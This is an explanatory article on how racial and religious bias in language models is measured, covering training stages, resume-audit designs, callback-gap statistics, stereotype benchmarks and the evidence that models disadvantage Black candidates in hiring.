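# Racial and religious bias in language models, from base models to chat models

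## How language models are trained, and what bias means here

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and employers, lenders and universities can use the same models to sort applications. A model shows racial or religious bias when its output changes systematically with a person's race or religion while everything else about the case stays the same. Researchers have tested for such bias many times, often with resumes. In some tests models rate Black or Muslim people lower, in others they favour them, and in others the difference is close to zero. The tested models also differ in age and amount of training, so comparing the results requires first understanding how developers train a model.

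### The stages of training

Training starts with a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers. Developers feed it text and adjust the numbers, over and over, so that the network gives a higher probability to whatever text in fact came next. The unit of text is the token, a word or a piece of one. For a passage of tokens $x_1, \dots, x_T$, training pushes down the quantity

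$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}),$$

which is large when the network gave the real next token a low probability.

Most developers keep their training data private, but the Allen Institute for AI, a research organisation, released the data for every stage of training its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes what went into each stage.

Pretraining is the first stage and by far the longest. The Olmo 3 mix holds about 5.9 trillion tokens, of which 76% come from web pages, 14% from academic documents and 7% from computer code. Ettinger and colleagues began with 252.6 billion web documents. They removed spam, adult sites, pages of extreme length and anything a classifier did not label as English, then deleted duplicates, which left 9.7 billion. They used a second classifier to score those for quality, then repeated the best pages several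 times and dropped the worst. The examples of good text used to train that classifier were largely popular explanations and chatbot conversations.

People wrote most of this material, and it carries what they wrote about one another. A common measure of how strongly a text collection ties two words $u$ and $v$ together is pointwise mutual information,

$$\log \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)},$$

which rises above zero when the words occur together more often than independent words would. If the word "Muslim" has a high value with words for violence, a model that predicts the text well will reproduce the link. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, conjecture that models acquire stereotypes in just this way, as frequent word pairings that come along with the language itself. Filtering could matter too, though less obviously. None of the filters described above targets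 race or religion, but a quality score that rewards one register of English could thin out writing in others, African American English among them.

Mid-training comes next. The term is recent, and *OctoThinker* (2025) traces its first reported use to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. There is no standard definition, so *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) provisionally defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses more specialised data and is usually shorter than pretraining but longer than post-training. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also describes it as a bridge between the two, and says it strengthens skills such as mathematics, coding and reasoning.

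Olmo 3's mid-training used 100 billion tokens. Roughly 6% were instructions with answers and another 8% were "thinking traces", in which a model works through a problem step by step. Developers commonly wait until after mid-training to release a base model, meaning one that has not yet gone through post-training. A base model from 2025 may therefore have already trained on many helpful answers. Part of Olmo 3's instruction data came from a collection called Tülu 3, which also supplied safety prompts for post-training, so the model may learn some lessons about sensitive subjects before post-training officially begins.

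Post-training covers everything after that, and it usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts, attach a good reply to each, and train the model to produce such replies. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI hired 40 contractors to label data and used about 13,000 prompts at this step, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The Olmo 3 set for ordinary chat has 2.15 million examples. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring Decisions* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) counted 110,295 of them as safety data, which teaches a model, among other things, to turn down harmful requests. About 5% of the safety examples, or some 5,600 conversations, mention race, and a smaller number are about how people of a given race are or should be treated. These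 examples are the most direct instruction about groups that the model receives. Their content also depends on who writes the replies, which is often another model. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before answering, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 generated the replies to safety prompts, so any patterns in how it discussed race or religion could carry over.

In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between replies. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors rank four to nine replies to the same prompt. They then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the rankings, and used its scores to adjust the language model. The contractors were an unusual group, since OpenAI had screened them for their ability to spot toxic and otherwise sensitive text. The researchers wrote that the procedure fits the model to the preferences of the contractors and the research team,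 not to any broader notion of human values. Olmo 3's training skips the reward model and directly raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. For its reasoning version, no person compared the replies. The preferred reply came from a large model and the rejected reply from a much smaller one. A model could therefore pick up attitudes to race from the people who rank the replies or, when nobody ranks them, from the models that write them.

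In reinforcement learning, the last stage, the model produces several replies to each prompt. Each reply gets a score, and training makes the replies that score above the group's average more likely. A program can check a mathematical answer or run a piece of code, and the resulting score has nothing to do with race. General conversation, which made up about a fifth of the prompts in this stage for the reasoning version, has no answer key, so another language model gave each reply a score between 0 and 1. The trained model may learn whatever the scoring model rewards in replies about race or religion.

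Post-training might also change how a model treats groups without teaching it anything about them. A model that has learned to take account of every detail in a prompt will also take account of a name or a stated religion.

A model's age matters because post-training has become more extensive over time. Early instruction-tuned models, released in 2022 and 2023, include the Instruct series of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. Later chat models, released from 2024 on, have often had far more post-training data, much of it generated by other models, and more reinforcement learning. These groups are based on release date, so two models in the same group can have had quite different training.

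### Why base models and chat models are hard to compare

A base model continues text. Ouyang and colleagues give examples of prompts to the original GPT-3, and many are unfinished documents, such as a list headed "Baby name ideas for a boy" with two names filled in and nothing after the number 3. InstructGPT's users could write an instruction, such as "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". Given that instruction, a base model might supply five ideas, but it might equally continue with the next exercise from a self-help worksheet, because such lines often follow one another on the web. Supervised fine-tuning makes the answer the likely continuation, and a chat model still replies by predicting tokens.

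This makes it hard to measure how post-training changed a model's bias. The obvious test is to give the same hiring task to a base model and to the chat model built from it. Wang, Shen and Thaler did this by giving models two resumes and an instruction to print "1" or "2". They had to leave out one base model because it needed too many retries to produce a valid answer. Yahia and colleagues had the same problem with multiple-choice questions. Model versions saved before mid-training often gave no usable answer, even after five worked examples. A chat model can also fail to give a usable answer, by declining to choose.

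Even when a base model gives valid answers, a small gap between Black and white candidates can mean either that the model weighs their qualifications even-handedly or that it ignores them. For example, a model that picks either candidate half the time, regardless of race or qualifications, has a gap of zero. To distinguish between these cases, a researcher has to check whether qualifications affect the model's choices.

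The format of the prompt also complicates comparisons between base and chat models. Chat models train on special markers that separate the user's turn from the reply, and Ettinger and colleagues deliberately kept these out of Olmo 3's mid-training. A prompt with the markers is therefore unfamiliar to the base model, while a prompt without them is unusual for the chat model. Researchers can avoid much of this problem by comparing the probabilities that each model gives to two fixed sentences, which requires no answer, but they are then measuring something other than a hiring decision.

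### Bias as a measured difference

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, use "bias" for a systematic shift in a model's decisions that the presence or absence of some attribute causes. In the simplest case a researcher makes two versions of an application that differ only in the cue to the person's group, such as a name, and compares how often the model approves each:

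$$\Delta = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group A}) - P(\text{yes} \mid \text{group B}).$$

A value of 0.03 means three more approvals in every hundred for group A. Whether those three approvals are unjust is a separate question.

Other writers include injustice in the definition of bias. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) uses Friedman and Nissenbaum's (1996) definition, in which biased computer systems "systematically and unfairly discriminate against certain individuals or groups". Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) argue in *Language (Technology) is Power* that nobody can analyse bias without making value judgements, because the analysis treats some behaviour as good and some as harmful. They want researchers to state whom a behaviour harms, how, and why. That is a reasonable demand, and a number alone does not meet it. But researchers who study hiring models disagree about which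 group gains, a more basic question that the descriptive sense of bias lets them debate before they turn to justice.

Keeping the two apart also matters because people sometimes want a model to treat groups differently. Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, point out that "discriminate" can mean to tell groups apart or to do so unjustly, and that most tests of language models don't separate these meanings. In one of their cases, a shop forbids staff to wear anything on their heads. American law requires employers to reasonably accommodate religious practice, so a model that treated a hijab exactly like a baseball cap would get the law wrong.

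Hiring tests are usually based on the standard that applicants who differ only in race should fare equally, so a gap in either direction is a fault. Someone who agrees on the figures but regards preference as a remedy for past exclusion may accept a gap that favours Black candidates and still condemn the reverse.

### Associations and decisions

Some tests of bias involve no decision at all. Yahia and colleagues give the example of two sentences, one describing Italy as full of lazy people and the other as full of diligent people. The researcher computes

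$$\log P(\text{stereotyped sentence}) - \log P(\text{opposite sentence}),$$

with an adjustment for length, and a positive value means that the model gives the stereotype the higher probability. This is a stereotyped association. Nobody has applied for anything.

Bias can also be an unequal decision. Arcuschin and colleagues describe two loan applications with identical finances that differed in one sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4, a chat model from Anthropic, approved one and rejected the other.

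Blodgett and colleagues connect these with two kinds of harm. A system can demean or stereotype a group, or it can distribute jobs and credit unfairly. About a fifth of the 146 papers they reviewed on bias in language systems gave unfair distribution of resources or opportunities as a reason for concern, but only four papers proposed a way to measure it. Many of the rest assumed that stereotypes would eventually affect tasks such as resume screening, which may be true but needs evidence. A model can give a stereotyped sentence a high probability because people often write such sentences, and still choose evenly between applicants from different groups. It could even favour the stereotyped group. *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) therefore tested the same models for both stereotypes and unfair decisions, by having them pair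 words with groups and recommend which of two people should apply for which job.

### Four readings of the evidence

Researchers and commentators can read the published tests in four main ways. The first is that models disadvantage Black, Muslim and other minority people because they learn society's prejudices from its text and carry them into decisions. The second is that later chat models favour these groups over equally qualified others, probably because of post-training. The third is that post-training hides prejudice without removing it, so a model that treats a stated race or religion with care still shows prejudice when the cue is indirect, such as a dialect. The fourth is that the design of the test decides the result, so the same model can seem to favour, disfavour or ignore a group depending on how the researcher signals group membership and asks for the decision.

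## How racial bias in resume selection is measured

Most tests of racial bias in hiring models copy the correspondence audit, a method economists use to study human employers. Researchers submit applications that differ only in a cue to the applicant's race, usually the name, and compare how often each group hears back. They usually compare the results for language models with those for human employers.

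### Field experiments on human employers

For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan sent 4,870 fictitious resumes in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. They randomly gave half the resumes distinctively white names, such as Emily Walsh, and half distinctively Black names, such as Jamal Jones, so differences in qualifications could not explain a difference in callbacks. Employers responded to 9.65% of the resumes with white names and 6.45% of those with Black names, a callback gap of 3.20 percentage points. An extra year of experience raised the callback rate by about 0.4 points, so a white name had roughly the same effect as eight extra years of experience.

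Most of these employers (83%) called nobody, and so showed no preference. Among the other 220 employers, 63 treated the two groups equally, 111 favoured the white applicants and 46 favoured the Black applicants. A stronger resume also helped white applicants more, raising the callback rate from 8.5% to 10.8% for white names but only from 6.2% to 6.7% for Black names.

The experiment depended on employers inferring race from the names. Bertrand and Mullainathan found names in Massachusetts birth records that were much more common in one racial group, then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they associated with each. They dropped names such as Maurice and Jerome, which are distinctively Black in the records but that many people did not recognise as such. Names can also suggest social class, so they compared callback rates with the average education of mothers who chose each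 name, and found little relationship. The experiment left out the many Black Americans without distinctive names, and it measured callbacks rather than job offers. Audits of language models that use names share both limits.

Kline, Rose and Walters ran a much larger audit for *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), sending 83,643 applications for entry-level jobs at 108 very large companies. Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names and 23.0% of those with Black names. The gap varied widely between companies, and the fifth of companies with the worst records accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost.

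*The State of Hiring Discrimination* (Lippens, Vermeiren and Baert, 2021) pooled 306 experiments from many countries, with over 900,000 applications. It estimated that Black applicants received 36% fewer positive responses than comparable majority applicants. The version published in 2023 lowers this to 32%, according to Wang, Shen and Thaler, who use it as their human benchmark. By the same measure, the shortfall in Kline and colleagues' experiment was about 8%. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large employers may be less biased. They also point out that their applicants had an unusually high contact rate, which makes the same percentage-point gap smaller in relative terms.

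It is unclear whether human employers discriminate less than they used to. Quillian and Lee analyzed 90 studies in six countries and found no average change since 1969, according to Northwestern University's *Racial discrimination in hiring remains a persistent problem* (2023). Lippens and colleagues, however, found a decline in ethnic discrimination in Europe. In *Different Market, Same Treatment?*, Devos, Lippens and colleagues (2026) estimate that the racial gap in response rates is about 15% larger in hiring than in renting, so a figure from one field may not hold in another.

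### Building an audit of a language model

To audit a model, researchers give it a prompt containing a job posting and an application, and ask for a decision. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) closely followed the design of Kline and colleagues' human experiment. They drew about 6,000 real entry-level postings from a similar mix of firms and generated four pairs of candidates for each, for a total of 24,024 pairs. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, and differed only in first and last name.

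Generated resumes allow this exact matching, but they may be tidier than real ones. In the supplement to *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues instead used real applications for teaching jobs, including interview transcripts. They removed names, colleges, pronouns and mentions of ethnic background, then inserted new names and colleges. A simple statistical model could still predict the real applicant's race from the redacted text about as well as from the original. An application may therefore contain clues to a different race from the one its new name suggests.

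An audit whose paired resumes differ only in the name also can't measure how much weight a model gives to qualifications. Wang, Shen and Thaler therefore made 100 candidate profiles for each of 177 occupations and paired candidates who differed in skills, education and experience as well as in group. They then estimated how much each difference affected the model's choices, which shows whether a model with a small racial gap is ignoring the resumes.

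Researchers must also choose how to signal an applicant's race, and that choice can change the result. Kline and colleagues counted a first name as distinctive if more than 90% of the people who had it were of one race, and Gao and colleagues used names from the Kline lists. Gaebler and colleagues picked names from North Carolina voter records, then checked them by asking each model to identify the applicant's race. The answers mostly matched the intended race, although some weaker models often gave no usable answer. Wang, Shen and Thaler stated each candidate's race in a block of text near the top of the resume. This ensures that the resume includes the information, but employers seldom see it in that form.

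Researchers must also choose the audit format, the kind of answer they ask the model to give. Gao and colleagues showed one candidate at a time and asked for a "yes" or "no" to a phone screen. Gaebler and colleagues asked for ratings from 1 to 5, which can reveal a preference too slight to change who gets an interview. Wang, Shen and Thaler showed two resumes and asked for the better candidate, so the model had to choose one even if it would have accepted both. They also randomised the order of the resumes and adjusted for its effect in their calculations, because models may favour whichever comes first.

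Gao and colleagues prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and reply with one word. Gaebler and colleagues asked for a paragraph on the applicant's strengths and weaknesses before asking for the ratings. To check that their results did not depend on a particular wording, they had GPT-4 translate the instructions into a foreign language and back. The new versions used different words, such as "educator" instead of "teacher", but the estimated racial differences in GPT-3.5's ratings changed only modestly.

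Decoding settings determine how the model's probabilities become an answer. The model gives each possible next token $i$ a score $z_i$, and a setting called the temperature, $T$, controls how strongly the scores count:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}.$$

As the temperature $T$ approaches zero, the model always picks the token with the highest score. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero so that each application would get a single repeatable answer. This avoids repeated runs but discards information about how probable the answer was. Changing the name could move the probability of "yes" from 51% to 99% without changing the answer, while a move from 51% to 49% would flip it.

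At higher temperatures, a model can give different answers about the same application on different runs. Gaebler and colleagues used each model's default temperature, and in early trials the ratings of a single applicant varied by around half a point. They wanted to detect average differences as small as a tenth of a point, which requires many ratings, from either many applications or repeated runs.

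Some replies contain no usable answer, and Gao and colleagues leave those out. Gaebler and colleagues got unusable replies almost a quarter of the time from Mixtral 8x7B, but hardly ever from the most advanced models. Leaving out these replies does little harm if they are equally common for every group, but the remaining answers could be misleading if a model refused to judge Black applicants more often than others.

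### The callback gap and McNemar's test

GPT-3.5-turbo, an early instruction-tuned model from OpenAI, was the oldest of the fourteen models that Gao and colleagues tested. Its callback rate was 91%. Each pair of candidates had one of four outcomes. The counts here for pairs in which both candidates got the same answer are approximate, because they are calculated from the rounded callback rate.

| | Black name: yes | Black name: no |
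|---|---|---|
| **White name: yes** | about 21,200 | 953 |
| **White name: no** | 443 | about 1,500 |

Let $a$ be the number of pairs in which both candidates got a yes, $b$ the number in which only the white name did, $c$ the number in which only the Black name did, and $n$ the total. The callback rate is $(a+b)/n$ for white names and $(a+c)/n$ for Black names. Subtracting one from the other gives the callback gap:

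$$\frac{a+b}{n} - \frac{a+c}{n} = \frac{b-c}{n} = \frac{953-443}{24{,}024} = 0.0212.$$

GPT-3.5 favoured white names by 2.12 percentage points. This gap comes entirely from the 1,396 pairs, about 6% of the total, in which the model accepted one resume and rejected the other. When it accepted both, the acceptances cancel out, and when it rejected both, there are none to count.

Could a difference of this size be chance? If the model had no tendency to favour either race, each discordant pair would be like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses the expected number of heads is 698, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1396}/2$, or about 19. The white name won 953 times, more than 13 standard deviations above what chance would predict. McNemar's test expresses the same comparison as a single number, with a small correction because counts are whole numbers:

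$$\chi^2 = \frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{509^2}{1396} \approx 186.$$

With no real preference, this number would exceed 3.84 only 5% of the time, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

The choice of resumes affects the callback gap and McNemar's statistic differently. If Gao and colleagues had added another 24,024 pairs of clearly unqualified candidates, and the model had rejected them all, the gap would have halved to 1.06 points because $n$ would have doubled, but McNemar's statistic would still have been 186. A small gap can therefore result from having few borderline candidates in the audit, as well as from little bias in the model.

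A model can respond to the names and still show a gap near zero. GPT-oss-120b, a later OpenAI model in the same audit, gave different answers in 2,803 pairs, twice as many as GPT-3.5, but those answers favored each race about equally often. Only the names differed within a pair, so they must have changed the answers. Comparing pairs of names from the same racial group would show how often a model changes its answer for reasons unrelated to race.

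### Percentage points and ratios

Researchers report the ratio between callback rates as well as the gap, because a gap of two percentage points can be large or small depending on the rates. If employers call back 6% of white applicants and 4% of Black applicants, a white applicant needs about 17 applications for each callback on average, and a Black applicant needs 25. If the rates are 60% and 58%, both need fewer than two.

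The adverse impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a rule of thumb in American employment law, a ratio below 0.8 is a warning sign of discrimination. The log discrimination ratio is the natural logarithm of one group's selection rate divided by another's, with qualifications held equal. Zero means equal treatment, and a negative value in the table means Black applicants were selected less often.

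| | White names | Black names | Gap favouring white names | Adverse impact ratio | Log discrimination ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low callback rate (invented) | 6% | 4% | 2.0 points | 0.67 | −0.41 |
| High callback rate (invented) | 60% | 58% | 2.0 points | 0.97 | −0.03 |
| Bertrand and Mullainathan | 9.65% | 6.45% | 3.2 points | 0.67 | −0.40 |
| Kline and colleagues | 25.1% | 23.0% | 2.1 points | 0.92 | −0.09 |
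| GPT-3.5 | about 92% | about 90% | 2.1 points | 0.98 | −0.02 |

GPT-3.5's gap was roughly the same as that of the human employers in Kline and colleagues' experiment, where the headline figure is 2.1 points. Gao and colleagues write that the model's gap was larger, but they give the experiment's figure as 1.6 points. In proportion to the callback rate, GPT-3.5's gap was much smaller than the employers'. But the ratio of acceptance rates can make bias look trivial when a model accepts nearly everyone. GPT-3.5 rejected about 10% of Black names and 8% of white names, so a Black applicant was around a quarter more likely to be rejected.

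The four-fifths rule was designed for real applicants, whose qualifications may differ between groups, so a low ratio can arise even when race itself has no effect on a model's ratings. A model can also pass the rule when race does affect its ratings, as GPT-3.5 does. The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. Gaebler and colleagues calculated it for the real applicants at different cut-offs on their five-point scale. For GPT-3.5, they found near parity at the lowest cut-off and some evidence of disparities at higher ones. Almost all the models they tested would break the rule at some cut-off.

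Taking logarithms makes equal effects in opposite directions the same size. If one group's rate is half another's, the ratio is 0.5 or 2, depending on which group comes first, and the logarithms are −0.69 and +0.69. This is convenient for averaging many studies. The uncertainty is also easy to calculate. If $y_1$ of $n_1$ applicants from one group succeed, and $y_2$ of $n_2$ from the other, Devos and colleagues give the standard error as

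$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{y_1} - \frac{1}{n_1} + \frac{1}{y_2} - \frac{1}{n_2}}.$$

Bertrand and Mullainathan's experiment produced about 157 callbacks for Black names and 235 for white names, a ratio of 0.67. The standard error of the log ratio is about 0.10, so the 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 0.55 to 0.81. Because callbacks are rare in human audits, the size of the effect remains this uncertain even with thousands of applications.

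Wang, Shen and Thaler calculate the log discrimination ratio from choices between two candidates. They model the odds that candidate $i$ beats candidate $j$ as

$$\log \frac{P(\text{select } i)}{P(\text{select } j)} = \beta \, \Delta\text{race} + \text{differences in qualifications} + \text{order},$$

with similar terms for gender and disability. The number $\beta$ is the log discrimination ratio for race. A ratio of 1.08, for example, means that a Black candidate would win about 52% of the time against an equally qualified white candidate.

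Such figures are hard to compare in size with ratios from yes-or-no audits, because a forced choice always has one winner and one loser. GPT-3.5's answers show how large the effect can be. Its log discrimination ratio was −0.02 across all pairs. Among the discordant pairs alone, the Black name won 443 times and the white name 953 times, and the logarithm of 443/953 is −0.77. Comparing a model's forced choices with human callbacks can therefore show which group each favours, but it is a poor guide to which is more biased.

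### Related answers and repeated tests

The usual formulas for uncertainty assume that observations are independent. Gao and colleagues' 24,024 pairs came from 6,006 job postings, and the four pairs for each posting may get similar answers because the job is the same. Researchers who ignore such groups, called clusters, may count partly the same evidence several times and underestimate their uncertainty.

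One way to account for clustering by job posting is to resample whole postings. Gao and colleagues drew 6,006 postings at random from their set, allowing repeats, calculated the gap, and did this 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for GPT-3.5 ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. The ordinary formula for paired data, which ignores clusters, gives the same interval. This is probably because both candidates in a pair apply for the same job, so a posting that leads the model to rate candidates more favorably affects both.

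Gaebler and colleagues made several versions of each real application, so they clustered their data by original applicant. Wang, Shen and Thaler clustered theirs by occupation. None of these adjustments accounts for choices that stay fixed throughout an audit. Gao and colleagues used one prompt for every decision, so their interval shows how much the gap might vary with other postings of the same kind, but not with other instructions.

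Testing many models also makes false positives more likely. At the usual 5% threshold, a researcher who tested 14 unbiased models would have about a 51% chance of finding a "significant" bias in at least one, if the tests were independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here $0.05/14 \approx 0.0036$. GPT-3.5's p-value is well below this threshold, but two other models' gaps are no longer significant.

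That correction is strict because it limits the chance of even one false alarm. To identify which of their 108 companies discriminated, Kline and colleagues instead limited the expected share of false alarms among the companies they flagged. With a 5% limit, they flagged 23 companies for discriminating against Black applicants, and about one of those might be a mistake.

### Stereotype benchmarks

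Much of the research on bias in language models uses stereotype benchmarks, which are fixed sets of sentences or questions, rather than resumes. Two common benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, compare the probabilities a model gives to paired sentences. StereoSet items keep the group the same and change the description, as does the pair about lazy and diligent Italians from Yahia and colleagues. Many CrowS-Pairs items change the group instead, as in the invented pair "The Black tenant never paid on time" and "The white tenant never paid on time". The score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped version the higher probability, and 50% means no overall lean.

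BBQ (Bias Benchmark for Question Answering) gives the model multiple-choice questions. An item in its style might say that a Black man and a white man were waiting outside a bank, and ask which of them was planning to rob it. The model can choose either man or an answer such as "not enough information", which is correct. A second version adds a fact that settles the question, to test whether the model follows the evidence when it conflicts with a stereotype.

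These benchmarks take little compute to run, but a score of 60% on StereoSet cannot be converted into a callback gap. The score counts how often a model prefers the stereotype, not how strongly, and the test sentences contain no job or qualifications that could outweigh the stereotype. The benchmarks can also give conflicting results on race. Yahia and colleagues compared models trained with and without text from the discussion site Reddit and found that leaving it out moved the race scores on CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet in opposite directions.

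The BBQ benchmark comes closer to testing a decision, but the right answer to its ambiguous questions is to refuse to choose. A model could learn to give that answer every time and still prefer one group when an employer asks it to pick between two resumes.

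## The case that models disadvantage Black candidates

The argument for this view is that a model trained to predict what people write will reproduce their prejudices, including those about Black people. When an employer asks the model to judge an application, it predicts a reply that a real hiring manager would plausibly give. Real employers call back Black applicants less often, so a model that imitates them well would do the same, even if nobody intended it.

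If the argument is right, the same bias against Black people should appear in the training text, in what base models write about them, and in models' hiring decisions.

### From training text to generated text

*The Pile* (2021), which introduced an 800-gigabyte text collection for training language models, counted which words appeared near phrases such as "black man" and "white woman". It used phrases because "black" and "white" alone often have nothing to do with race. The four words most skewed towards Black people were "unarmed", "civil", "criminal" and "scary". The words around Black people also had a lower average sentiment than those around any other racial group. The average was negative for every group, perhaps because news reports often mention race when they describe a suspect. Counts like these mix prejudice with reporting about prejudice. For example, "unarmed" probably comes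 largely from coverage of police shootings, which is negative in tone but not hostile to the victims.

Base models trained on web text show a similar pattern. Brown and colleagues (2020) tested seven models of different sizes in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They gave each model openings such as "The Black man was very" and generated 800 continuations of each opening. They then scored the words that appeared disproportionately with each race using SentiWordNet, a dictionary of word sentiment. On their scale of −100 to 100, "horrid" scored −87.5 and "amicable" 87.5. The words associated with Black people had the lowest average score in five of the seven models, while those associated with Asian people had the highest in three. The differences shrank only slightly in the larger models.

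Brown and colleagues cautioned that their prompts forced the models to talk about race, and that a passage about slavery gets a low score whatever its attitude to enslaved people. Still, *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports a similar result for a base model three times the size of GPT-3. In a similar test, negative words appeared considerably more often with Black people than with white or Asian people. The researchers called the bias severe.

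The gap looks weaker in the more recent *From Minds to Models* (2026), which scored the sentiment of 378 responses from three GPT models on a scale from −1 to 1. The average score was 0.60 for responses about Europeans, 0.45 for those about African Americans and 0.35 for a control condition. With 42 responses per group, the difference between 0.60 and 0.45 is only about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be due to chance.

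### Hiring decisions based on names

Sentiment is a long way from a job offer. In 2024 several teams tested whether models would also discriminate when they had to choose.

An, Acquaye and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Discriminate in Hiring Decisions*, had five early instruction-tuned models write over two million emails telling applicants the outcome of their application. The prompt gave a first name and, in most versions, a job title and a sentence about the applicant's qualifications. It did not specify whether to accept or reject the applicant, which left the outcome to the model. The researchers used 50 names for each combination of gender and white, Black or Hispanic ethnicity. They then removed the names and trained a classifier to sort the emails into acceptances and rejections.

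The researchers concluded that models tend to favour white applicants, but this is hard to see when comparing them with Black applicants. The table averages the acceptance rates for men and women across the seven job settings in which the researchers tested all five models.

| Model | White names | Black names | Hispanic names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 53.8% | 54.6% | 53.9% |
| Llama 2 7B | 49.7% | 50.5% | 48.9% |
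| Llama 2 13B | 34.9% | 33.3% | 32.1% |
| Llama 2 70B | 26.6% | 27.6% | 26.7% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.2% | 25.8% | 26.3% |

Three models accepted candidates with Black names slightly more often than those with white names, and two did the reverse. Hispanic men had the lowest acceptance rate of the six groups in three models, and Black women had significantly above-average rates in three.

The study's results for borderline candidates support the view better. The researchers varied the stated qualifications for three of the models, and all three accepted "somewhat qualified" white men more often than "somewhat qualified" Black men. The gap was 4.2 percentage points for Mistral 7B, 3.0 for Llama 2 13B and 0.6 for Llama 2 7B. Prejudice has the most room to affect borderline decisions, because very strong or very weak qualifications largely settle the outcome. Mistral, for example, accepted at least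 98% of "highly qualified" applicants from every group. But among "somewhat qualified" applicants, it accepted 51% of Black women and 43% of white women, which a general prejudice against Black people would not produce.

Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues (2024), in *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin*, found a much stronger preference for white names by making the models choose between candidates. They gave GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B, a later chat model from Meta, an occupation and four first names: one white, one Black, one Hispanic and one Asian. They told the models that the candidates had similar education and experience, and asked for the best one. They repeated this 200 times for each of 40 occupations, separately for men's and women's names.

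GPT-3.5 chose white women's names most often in 35 of the 40 occupations. Among men, white names came first in 30 of the 38 occupations where the differences were statistically significant. Black names came first in only one occupation for each gender, and the researchers single out rapper as the job for which GPT-3.5 disproportionately picked them. Llama 3 had similar but weaker preferences. The number of first places is a weak measure of the size of the preference, because a group can come first by a small margin. The prompts also contained no resumes, only names and the job, so the test simulates hiring poorly but measures the association between names and jobs fairly directly. GPT-3.5's choices roughly tracked the racial make-up of the American workforce in each occupation.

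The same models behaved differently when they set salaries. Nghiem and colleagues showed them one candidate at a time, with a short biography, and asked for a salary. Both models offered Black men more than white men with the same biography in 16 of 28 occupations. GPT-3.5 offered them less in one occupation and Llama 3 in two. Most of the differences were under 2%. The researchers suspect that post-training explains why the models often passed over candidates with Black names but offered them higher salaries, though they did not test this. Without the biographies, GPT-3.5 again favored white men, offering them the highest salaries in all nine occupations where its offers differed significantly between groups.

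In *The Silicon Ceiling*, Armstrong, Liu and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 score complete resumes from 1 to 100. They used one resume for each of ten occupations and put 32 names on each. They ran every combination 50 times with each of three instructions, which gave 48,000 scores. When they asked for an overall rating, Black names scored 0.91 points lower than white names, Hispanic names 0.75 lower and Asian names 1.14 lower. When they asked how likely the model was to interview or hire the candidate, which is closer to an employer's decision than a general rating, race had no significant effect.

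Armstrong and colleagues found clearer stereotypes when they asked GPT-3.5 to write resumes for the same names. It listed Spanish as a language on 65% of the resumes with Hispanic names, and gave 15 of the 80 people with Asian names jobs or schooling in Asia, although the prompt said only that they were applying for work in the United States. It never gave a Black person an engineering job, but this is weak evidence because the 320 resumes included only 23 engineering jobs. The model evidently had racial associations that barely affected its scores. Supporters of the view can argue that those associations might affect other tasks, though critics can reply that scoring is the task that matters.

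### Searching resumes with embedding models

The most lopsided result of 2024 came from Wilson and Caliskan at the University of Washington. They tested software that retrieves resumes, in roughly the way a search engine retrieves web pages. An embedding model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called a vector, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The software then ranks resumes by how close their vectors are to the vector for the job description. A common measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between the vectors,

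$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{r} \cdot \mathbf{j}}{\|\mathbf{r}\| \, \|\mathbf{j}\|},$$

where $\mathbf{r}$ is the vector for the resume and $\mathbf{j}$ the vector for the job. If changing the name moves $\mathbf{r}$ away from $\mathbf{j}$, the applicant drops in the ranking.

Wilson and Caliskan attached 120 first names to more than 550 real resumes and used three models to compare the resumes with over 500 job listings. According to the University of Washington's *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (2024), the models favoured white names 85% of the time and Black names 9% of the time. They never favoured Black men's names over white men's. Between Black women's and Black men's names, they favoured the women's in 67% of cases and the men's in 15%.

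These percentages are shares of 27 tests, one for each combination of three models and nine occupations, according to Brookings' *Gender race and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, the researchers' own summary. The 85% therefore does not mean that a white applicant beat an equally qualified Black applicant 85% of the time. A small but consistent difference in similarity could produce the same figure.

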